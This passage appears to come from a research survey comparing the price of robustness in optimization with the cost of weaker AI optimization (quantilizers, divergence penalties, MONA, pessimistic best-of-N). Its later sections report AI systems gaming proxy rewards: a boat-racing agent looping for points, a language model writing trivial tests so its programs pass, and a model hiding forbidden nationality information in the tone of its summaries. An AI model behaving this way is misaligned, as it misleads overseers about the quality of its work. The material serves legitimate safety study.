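Up to ε = 0.2, the ranking of the bases hardly changes, so the price and the gain are both zero. From ε = 0.4 to 0.8, the price increases fivefold. Norris and colleagues write that most of the gain is available for under 3%, but in their figures the plan with a price of 2.1% achieves only a fifth of it. Each percentage point of price raises readiness by about 0.0045 both below and above ε = 0.4, so the price rises almost linearly with the protection achieved, even though it curves sharply when plotted against ε.

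A better method might also achieve the same readiness while sacrificing less. In a separate test on the same region, a simple rule that ranks bases by their worst scenario reached a readiness of 0.338, compared with 0.320 for the study's robust optimizer.

### Alternative routes and designs

A first-order price can be small if the shadow price is small, which happens when the planner has a good substitute for whatever the buffer holds back. Suppose 100 trucks would all take a 100 km road, and the planner wants at most 50 of them on any one road. If a parallel road is 102 km long, moving 50 trucks to it raises the total distance by 1%. If the only other route is 160 km long, moving them raises the total by 30%. The protection is the same in both cases, but each moved truck drives an extra 2 km in the first and 60 km in the second.

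Kilb and colleagues argue that transport networks often have many plans of nearly equal quality, so the price of robustness is often lower than planners expect. In their Philippine example, the robust plan cut traffic on the central corridor from 109 trucks to 38, while traffic rose from 1 truck to 25 on a western route and from 18 to 61 on an eastern one.

The truss and the Polish grid also had many nearly equivalent plans. The antenna apparently had none, and the next option for the company with two delivery vehicles was to add another. When a decision can't be divided, as with vehicles, the price of robustness changes in jumps, so neither the first-order nor the second-order formula applies.

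Planners can sometimes create an alternative. Gotoh and colleagues let their retailer pay a fee for the right to return unsold items at 0.75 each. With an order of 44, this lowers the sensitivity from 186 to 178 and leaves the average profit at 3.3. They assume the fee equals the average refund, but a real supplier would probably charge more.

### Which cases researchers publish

The table may understate the usual price of robustness. A paper promoting a robust method is more convincing if that price is low, and researchers choose their own test problems. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this bias is, but some of the selection is visible. Kilb and colleagues say that their method exploits networks with good alternative routes. Pessoa and colleagues left out routing problems whose costs rose by large factors because they considered them unrealistic.

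Leaving out problems that have no robust plan can matter even more. At the highest demand level in the routing experiments by Sungur and colleagues, the median price covers only 13 problems, while 58 others had no robust plan with the given fleet. At that level, the company usually needed more vehicles.

Some incentives have the opposite effect and raise the measured price of robustness. Researchers who want to show that nominal plans are dangerous look for fragile ones, such as the antenna, and protecting these tends to sacrifice a lot of performance. A paper that introduces a less cautious method benefits if the older robust method appears to sacrifice a lot too. Poss's variable budgets and the ALSO-X algorithm both come from such papers, so their comparisons may exaggerate how much performance the older methods give up.

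Of these cases, NETLIB is the least prone to such selection, because developers collected its problems to test solvers, not to make the price of robustness look low or high. When Roos and den Hertog protected NETLIB problems against coefficient errors of 1%, the price was still below 1% in most of them, although a few had no robust plan.

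## How AI optimization can be weakened and what that costs

The plans in the earlier sections had to withstand wrong data, but in AI the goal is often wrong too, because it is a **proxy objective**, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a game score or a rating from another model. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites a system trained to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. The system got its highest score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost over and over, without finishing the race.

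### When a higher score gives worse results

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a proxy diverges from the real goal. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The small model's score is the proxy reward, and the large model's score counts as the true reward.

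One of their methods was **best-of-n**, in which the language model writes n answers and the software returns the one with the highest proxy reward. As n grows, the returned answers differ more and more from what the model normally writes. A common measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, and averages this over the new answers. For best-of-n,

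KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d = √KL, the true reward closely followed the formula

true reward = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the starting point counts as zero. The true reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The proxy reward kept rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

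Ordinary random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward still brings half a point of true reward on average. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be worse among the unusual answers that a hard search finds. According to *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, a measure can fail in several ways once it becomes a target, and these failures tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger.

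### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach is to define acceptable behaviour mathematically and prove that the AI system keeps to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for doing this. A **world model** describes how the system's actions affect the world, a **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, and a **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation. For a self-driving car, the specification would contain driving rules and the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers.

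The proposal resembles robust optimization. A world model can't predict exactly what each person will do, so it may contain a set of possible behaviours, which serves as the uncertainty set. The verifier must then check the specification for every behaviour in the set. The guarantee also depends on the model being right. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, the chance that a proof covering 1,000 steps holds could be as low as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

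The proof covers only the harms the specification describes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is hard to define, and that a proxy for it may work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimizes against it. A stronger optimizer may therefore need a more accurate specification. Structural optimizers have the same problem with dangers their models leave out.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. But a system that maximizes profit within a safety specification still gains from any gap in that specification. The system would be less likely to find a gap if it searched less thoroughly for ways to profit.

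### Three ways to optimize less hard

Let U(a) be the proxy value of an action a, which can also be a whole plan.

**A gap rule** accepts any action whose value is within a set fraction g of the optimum:

U(a) ≥ (1 − g) · max U

Optimization software often stops this way to save time. With g = 2%, the system gives up at most 2% of the proxy value.

A **quantilizer** starts from a reference distribution D over actions, such as how often people would take each one. It ranks the actions by U and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to D. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimizer over the actions in D. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015).

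**A distance penalty** lets the system optimize freely but charges it for moving away from a reference policy π₀:

maximize (average of U under π) − λ · distance(π, π₀)

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Chatbot developers commonly use KL divergence as the distance. A larger λ keeps the system closer to its old behaviour.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

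Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a that the proxy objective leaves out. A quantilizer picks only from the best fraction q, so it can take an action at most 1/q times as often as the reference distribution does:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)h(a)

Expected harm is thus at most 1/q times the expected harm under the reference distribution, or 100 times when q = 1%. Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful, only that harmful actions are rare or mild enough in the reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

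The limit can't be lowered without knowing more, because all the harmful actions might be in the best fraction q. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy value.

The proof requires that hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose half the actions in the reference distribution have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half have a hidden harm of 10. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 50% might pick only from the harmful half. Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of limited size. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only imitation still has a guarantee.

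Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If a system quantilizes ten steps separately with q = 10%, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. To keep the factor at 10, the system would have to quantilize over whole ten-step plans.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can return an answer a only if a is among its n samples, which has probability at most n · D(a). Its expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the reference distribution, so best-of-100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1%.

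A small KL divergence doesn't prevent a single action from becoming far more likely. Suppose the reference policy takes a certain action once in a billion times and the new policy takes it 1% of the time. The action has become ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence can be as low as 0.15. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 86% and can make any action at most 16% more likely.

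### Choosing 100 of 200 items

Suppose an AI system has to choose 100 of 200 items whose values run evenly from 0 to 1. The best choice has a total value of 75. A random choice averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 2.05. If the reference distribution is a random choice, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks from the best 1% of random choices. If the totals are normally distributed, those choices average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about 50 + 2.67 × 2.05 = 55.

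This is 26% below the optimum. Even with q = one in a million, the average is 60, still 20% below. By comparison, full protection against 10% errors in the weights lowered the value of the 200-item knapsack by 5.5%.

The loss is so large because high and low values nearly cancel in a random choice, while the optimum is about 12 standard deviations above the average random choice. The loss grows with the number of items. With 10,000 of 20,000 items, the optimum is 7,500, a random choice averages 5,000, and a quantilizer with q = 1% reaches only about 5,054.

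A 2% gap rule guarantees a value of at least 73.5, but only about one in 10⁴² random choices is that good. A quantilizer restricted to these choices would need q ≈ 10⁻⁴², which is too small to give a meaningful limit on harm. Suppose one random choice in 10,000 causes serious damage that the item values don't include. The quantilizer with q = 1% would then cause that damage at most 1% of the time, whereas every choice the gap rule accepts might cause it.

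A better reference distribution reduces the loss much more than a smaller q does. Suppose the system can learn from a person who always leaves out the 80 least valuable items and picks 100 of the other 120 at random:

| Reference distribution | q | Average value | Loss | Limit on harm, relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 100 items | 100% (imitation) | 50 | 33% | 1 |
| Any 100 items | 1% | 55 | 26% | 100 |
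| Any 100 items | One in a million | 60 | 20% | 1,000,000 |
| 100 of the best 120 | 100% (imitation) | 70 | 6.7% | 1 |
| 100 of the best 120 | 1% | 72 | 4% | 100 |
| 100 of the best 120 | One in a million | 73 | 2% | 1,000,000 |

Just imitating this person gives better results than the best one-in-a-million random choice. But the limits in the last column are multiples of the harm each reference distribution causes, so a skilled but reckless person would be a bad person to imitate. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. For a task that nobody has done well before, there may be no distribution that is both safe and good.

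### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In another, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Carey used recorded games played by people as the reference distribution.

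In all three tasks, ordinary optimizers got a high proxy reward and a low true reward. The robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the optimizers, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 1%. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The proxy reward rose as q fell in the hopping and car tasks, but showed no clear trend in pinball.

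Small samples may be part of the reason. The best 1% of 3,835 hopping games is 38 games, while the best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four, which gives a network very little to learn from. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error from rewards. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the true reward unchanged. It had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

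*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for measuring the distance between policies with χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. The χ² divergence is the average ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities, minus 1. For the one-in-a-billion action, the χ² divergence is about 100,000, while the KL divergence is 0.15. The paper also applies χ² divergence to the situations a policy leads to, because small changes in each action can add up. For example, if a controller gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time, the patient's blood sugar can reach a dangerous level.

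If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. For r = 0.8, a χ² divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty has to be.

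The experiments covered several simulated tasks. In the traffic task, self-driving cars should shorten everyone's commute, but the proxy is average speed. An unpenalized car learned to stop on the on-ramp for good, so that traffic on the highway could move faster. In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and in the insulin task it gives priority to the cost of insulin. The chatbot task used a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the true reward. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

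| Task | Reference policy | Proxy only, no penalty | Best KL penalty on actions | Best penalty of any kind | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, the policies found actions with a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and did far worse than the reference policy. With the best penalty, they achieved 84% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in traffic, 86% in insulin and 21% in the pandemic. The remaining shortfall can't all be attributed to weaker optimization, because the policies in the last column also had a better objective. Training on the true reward is also an imperfect upper limit. In a fifth task,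 a small grid world, the best penalized policy scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 scored by the policy trained on the true reward.

The researchers chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a true reward of −54.35. A penalty five times as strong as the best one gave −1.85, which is only 32% of the possible improvement. A penalty that is too weak can therefore do far more harm than one that is too strong.

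### Shorter planning horizons

In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the AI system still optimizes fully, but only one step ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows, so a system can learn to take an early step only to make cheating easier later. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The overseer judges this without seeing what happens next.

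In one experiment, a language model wrote tests and then a program, and earned a proxy reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its proxy reward was high even though its programs did badly on better, hidden tests. With MONA, the model earned less proxy reward, but its programs did better on the hidden tests.

In another test, the model had to judge loan applications without using nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries and earned a very high proxy reward. MONA's proxy reward was lower, at about the best possible without nationality, so the whole loss came from giving up information the designers had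 forbidden the model to use.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's judgement is perfect, and that with a fallible expert's judgement it does at least as well as that expert. But it can then miss good plans that nobody understands in advance. The researchers give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers expect such a move to be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, and in 2025 they did not recommend the method for the AI systems of the time.

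### Pessimistic best-of-N sampling

A system can also keep searching hard but distrust unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so the prediction error shows how unfamiliar an answer is. The method then picks the answer with the highest

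proxy reward − λ · prediction error

This resembles a robust optimizer more than a quantilizer, because it looks for the maximum of a more cautious objective.

A language model with three billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The true reward is the percentage of correct answers:

| Questions | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | With penalty, best N | With penalty, N = 512 |
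|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty cannot raise the proxy reward of the chosen answer, since the reward model alone already picks the highest-scoring one. With 512 answers, the penalty raised the true reward by 9.6 percentage points on school mathematics. Generating fewer answers would also have limited the damage, but even with the best number of answers, the reward model alone was less accurate than the penalized method.

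On mixed reasoning, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar of 512 answers gave 22.1% accuracy, twice that of combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The reward model was apparently so unreliable there that optimizing for it at all made the results worse.

So the right amount of optimization depends on the task and the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimization gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Weaker optimization helps when the true reward rises and then falls, or falls throughout. It lowers the true reward when that reward rises throughout, and can leave a system at its worst point when the reward falls and then rises. Developers rarely know in advance which pattern they face. *Revisiting scaling laws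 for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the proxy as given and did not examine how far the human preference data behind it justify moving from the original policy.

### Tasks that need near-optimal answers

No published study seems to have measured how much performance is lost by optimizing less strongly in tasks where only a near-optimal answer is useful. The experiments above use deliberately flawed proxies, so weaker or more cautious optimization often improves the true reward. If the proxy is exactly right, as in Go or in finding the shortest delivery route, weaker optimization can't improve the true reward, and any loss in proxy reward is also a loss in true reward.

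Quantilizers are also hard to put into practice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a suitable q and the right reference distribution are difficult to choose. In a discussion published by Forethought, a researcher working on risk-averse AI describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

The loss would be easiest to measure in tasks with an exact score and a known optimum, such as benchmark routing problems. Researchers could run the same AI system with several values of q or λ and record how far each answer falls short of the optimum. They would also need a realistic reference distribution, because the loss depends on it. In the 200-item example, the loss at q = 1% was 26% with one reference and 4% with another.

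## Whether the price of robustness predicts the cost of weaker AI optimization

Many robust plans give up only a few percent of the objective value. AI systems that optimize less hard might also lose only a few percent, but this inference is untested, since no published source seems to make it.

The closest published view suggests the opposite. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, expects "a significant performance cost" from both quantilizers and "satisficers" because they restrict everything an agent plans and does. A satisficer takes the first action above a set value. The paper discusses robust training separately and says that its purest forms are costly but could be greatly improved. It gives no figures for either cost and notes that researchers haven't tested most of these methods in the most advanced AI systems.

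### The case for the inference

Robust and mild optimization both accept a worse score on a model because the model may be wrong. In both cases, the loss is relative to the model's optimum, which may be unattainable in practice, as it was for the nominal antenna. An AI system that gives up 5% of a flawed proxy score may lose nothing that people care about.

Some forms of mild optimization are mathematically equivalent to robust optimization. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove this for penalties that keep a policy close to a reference policy π₀. Suppose the proxy overstates the value of action a by e(a). For a single decision and a KL penalty of strength λ, the penalized policy has the best worst case over all errors that satisfy

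average of exp(e(a)/λ) under π₀ ≤ 1

This is an uncertainty set for the objective, and it allows larger overstatements for actions that π₀ rarely takes. With λ = 1, for example, it includes any proxy that overstates the value of one action that π₀ takes one time in a billion by 18 points and understates all others by 0.1, so nobody has to know which action is overstated.

Carey describes a similar uncertainty set for quantilizers. It contains every pattern of hidden harm that averages at most k under the reference distribution. If hidden effects are never beneficial, a quantilizer with the right q has the best guaranteed value, which is its average proxy value minus k/q. A quantilizer is therefore a robust optimizer, and the inference from the measured cases depends on whether its uncertainty set resembles theirs.

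### Listed and unlisted errors

In the measured cases, the planner knows that weights may be off by 10% or that the wind may change, and treats everything else as exact. Mild optimization is meant for errors that nobody has listed, so its uncertainty set has to include almost anything the proxy might leave out.

The earlier example of choosing 100 of 200 items shows how much this can matter. Suppose ten of the 100 most valuable items contain chemicals that catch fire only if all ten are packed together. If the ten are spread evenly over the valuable half, the results are roughly:

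| Method | Value lost, before any fire damage | How often a fire starts |
|---|---|---|
| Full optimization | 0% | Always |
| Full optimization with a rule against packing all ten | 0.04% | Never |
| Quantilizer, q = 1%, random choice as reference | 26% | 0.3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0.08% |

The rule reduces the load's value by almost nothing because the optimizer only has to swap one of the ten items for the best one it had left out. But nobody can write the rule without knowing about the chemicals. Protection against 10% errors in every item's value wouldn't help either, because the same 100 items would still be the best choice. The quantilizer reduces the danger without any knowledge of chemistry, but it gives up several hundred times as much value as the rule. It is still the better choice on average if a fire does more than about 20 units of damage, where a full load is worth 75.

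The loss from protecting against listed errors usually shrinks as the errors get smaller, but the loss from using a quantilizer hardly does. If the average hidden harm of a random choice is 0.01 units, the best q is about 1.4% and the guaranteed value is 54.5, which is 27% below the optimum. If the average harm is 100 times smaller, the guaranteed value rises only to 57.3, still 24% below. The robustness figures are therefore far too low as estimates of the loss from protecting against unlisted errors, at least when the reference distribution is as poor as random choice.

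Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a set between these extremes. They assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and they train a policy for the worst reward of this kind. They prove that

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

where g is the proxy gain and χ² is the distance from the reference policy, as defined in the previous section. Both gains are in standard deviations. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 1 has these guarantees:

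| Correlation r | Guaranteed true gain | Shortfall from the proxy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 92% |

The shortfall is a few percent only if the proxy is almost perfect. For their chatbot task, Liu and colleagues set r to 0.4, where this policy would have no guaranteed gain. But the shortfall is the gap between a promised value and a guaranteed one, and such gaps can be much larger than the actual loss. In the experiments, the robust policies did better in the worst case than policies trained with the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, and earned competitive true rewards.

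The guarantee also fails if the true reward lies outside the set. One version of the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the infection rate and the strictness of a lockdown. This version did best under the worst weights for those features, but Liu and colleagues found that its advantage shrank when the true reward included features absent from training, such as the political cost of a lockdown. Protecting against a narrower set sacrifices less performance, but the designer has to know what to put in the set.

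### A cautious optimum and a random choice

A robust optimizer searches as hard as an ordinary one. When the truss needed bracing or the Polish grid needed to shift its generation, the solver could pick the best of many nearly equivalent plans, which is partly why the price of robustness was low in those cases. A quantilizer picks at random among good plans and can easily miss the one that gives up the least. This is another reason why the robustness figures underestimate the loss from weaker AI optimization.

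The first steps of protection also differ in how much performance they lose. Norris and colleagues expect early increments of robustness to lose little in any well-posed problem, and in several of the measured cases they did. In the 200-item example, however, a quantilizer with q at one in a million already loses 20% and offers almost no protection. Raising q to 1% makes the limit on harm 10,000 times stricter and adds only six percentage points to the loss.

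A better reference distribution can reverse this comparison. When the 200-item quantilizer learned from a skilled person, its loss at q = 1% fell to 4%. If the reference is an AI model whose ordinary answers are close to the best possible, the loss could be smaller than most prices of robustness, which would then overestimate it. The robustness figures are irrelevant to a gap rule, because its designer sets the largest allowed loss directly.

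### Errors that the search finds

Full protection works whatever causes the errors, as long as they stay within the uncertainty set. Accepting some risk lowers the price of robustness, but it also requires assuming that the errors don't depend on the plan. That assumption is reasonable for a power grid, since the wind doesn't respond to the dispatch schedule. It is much less reasonable for a proxy objective, because a strong optimizer favours plans whose value the proxy overstates.

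Even random errors can defeat a safety buffer when an optimizer chooses among many plans. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error. A buffer of 1.645 standard deviations covers the error for any given plan 95% of the time. If the optimizer picks the plan with the highest estimate, that plan's error exceeds the buffer 99.4% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would require a buffer of about 3.3 standard deviations, and the buffer would have to grow as the optimizer considered more plans.

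The lowest figures in the earlier sections are therefore the least applicable to AI optimization. The 200-item knapsack lost 1.5% of its value when the risk of exceeding capacity was kept below 0.6%, but 5.5% under full protection. If the optimizer seeks out the errors, 5.5% is the better guide.

Tests on today's systems may also miss the problem. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries arising from a system's own optimization don't appear until the optimization is powerful enough. Mild optimization relies on the hope that cheating takes more optimization to find than the desired behaviour, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes as an intuition. If this is true of a task, some intermediate level of search finds the good plans and misses the harmful ones, but if cheating is easier to find, weakening the search removes the good plans first.

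### Weakening only part of a system

A planner can choose how much robustness to add to each constraint. A factory manager may hold a buffer for an uncertain delivery and none for a machine whose capacity is known exactly. Weaker search affects the harmless parts of a task as much as the dangerous ones, so the robustness figures are again too low as estimates of the performance lost to weaker AI optimization.

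Developers could limit the loss by weakening optimization only for some tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about safety measures that need a lot of computing power. If the measures make 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive, the total cost rises by only about 10%. The post suggests reserving them for critical work such as developing new AI models or moving a large company's database. Companies could also redesign their processes to keep critical work in a few places, just as they give only a few trusted employees direct access to bank accounts.

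The same arithmetic applies to weaker search. If an AI system quantilizes only the 1% of its tasks judged dangerous, and loses 26% of the value on each, it loses 0.26% of the total value, provided these tasks are as valuable as the others. But dangerous tasks are often the important ones, and if they account for 30% of the total value, the loss is 7.8%. This approach also doesn't protect against harm from a task that was wrongly judged routine.

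### Repeated losses and competition

Most of the measured prices apply to a single plan. If a delivery company loses 2% every day, it has lost 2% after 50 days, because each day's loss leaves the next day unaffected. If each step builds on the output of the one before, the losses multiply. A production line with 50 steps that each keep 98% of the parts delivers

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36% of the parts it started with. To keep 90%, each step may lose only about 0.2%. An AI agent that writes software or carries out research over many steps could be in the same position, so even an accurate figure for one decision would be much too low for the whole task.

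Later steps can sometimes make up for earlier losses, as the shop's second order did. Quantilizing over whole plans would also avoid the repeated loss, but it needs a reference distribution over whole plans, which is harder to get than one over single steps.

Competition can turn a small cost disadvantage into a total loss of business. If two hauliers bid for the same contracts and the customer always takes the lower price, a haulier whose costs are 2% higher may win nothing, and the exact percentage hardly matters. Structural engineers avoid this problem because building codes hold their competitors to the same safety targets. AI developers have a similar problem. According to the forum post, the standard objection to expensive safety measures is that a lab that adopts them loses business to one that doesn't.

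Mild optimization is especially vulnerable to this pressure because its strength often depends on a single number, such as q or λ. A comment on the online post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* quotes the researcher Abram Demski as wanting a theory that gives the best setting of this "slider" between alignment and capabilities. Carey's guarantee gives such a setting if the average hidden harm k is known. In practice k is a guess, so a company under pressure can choose a lower value to justify stronger optimization.

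Even an organization without competitors can be tempted by a small percentage saving. Balancing Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024), a British public agency that funds research. If weaker optimization raised that cost by 1%, the operator would pay another £70 million a year to protect against a danger that nobody could specify.

### Combining the two methods

An AI system could use robust constraints for the errors people know about and milder search for the rest. It would first discard all plans that violate a robust constraint, then quantilize among those that remain. If a share s of the reference distribution passes the constraints, the system takes any action at most 1/(s·q) times as often as the reference does, so

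expected harm ≤ (1/(s·q)) · expected harm under the reference

If half the reference plans pass, q has to be 2% instead of 1% to keep the factor at 100. If only one in 1,000 passes, the factor is 1,000 even when the system picks at random from all the plans that pass. The combination therefore works best when the reference plans already satisfy most of the constraints. In the chemicals example, a rule against packing all ten excludes only about one in 1,300 random choices, so it removes the known danger and hardly changes the limit on other harm.

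The combination also leaves some of the slack that a strong optimizer would remove, because a plan chosen at random from the good ones is rarely exactly at every limit.

Adding robust constraints still can't bring the total loss below that of the milder search alone. The constraints can only remove known dangers that would otherwise call for a larger q. One training method might handle both penalties and worst-case rewards. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning under safety limits and learning for the worst reward in an uncertainty set are special cases of the same robust problem.

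### An experiment with a hidden flaw

Researchers could measure the price of robustness and the cost of weaker AI optimization on the same problems, starting with packing and delivery problems whose exact optimum is known. Carey's three tasks and the five environments used by Liu and colleagues would be a useful second stage because they already have a proxy and a hidden true reward, although their true optimum is generally unknown.

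One team would prepare each problem in three versions. In the first, the proxy is exact, so every loss is real. The second has listed errors, such as weights that may be off by 10%. The third has a flaw kept secret from a second team, such as a harmful combination of items or an error in the scoring program that rewards strange routes. The second team would then run the same AI system with full optimization, several budgets of uncertainty, several values of q and λ, a gap rule, and robust constraints combined with milder search.

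For each run, the researchers would record the proxy value, the true value and whether the hidden harm occurred. Runs on the exact version would measure each method's price of robustness, and runs on the flawed version would show how much protection the method provides. The researchers should compare the methods at equal rates of harm because, as the radiotherapy studies showed, comparing plans with unequal protection can make either method's price of robustness look high. Measuring a harm rate of 1% to within about 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 10,000 runs per setting.

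The second team must also choose its settings without seeing the true score. It could, for example, pick the settings with the best worst-case reward, which is how Liu and colleagues chose r. Each quantilizer should be run with at least three reference distributions: random plans, plans made by experienced people, and the AI system's own unoptimized plans.

The inference would gain support if problems with a low price of robustness also had a low loss from milder search at the same rate of harm. The calculations above suggest that this will happen only with a good reference distribution. Repeating the experiment with stronger AI systems would show whether a setting that was safe for one system stays safe for a stronger one, which may find flaws that the weaker one missed.
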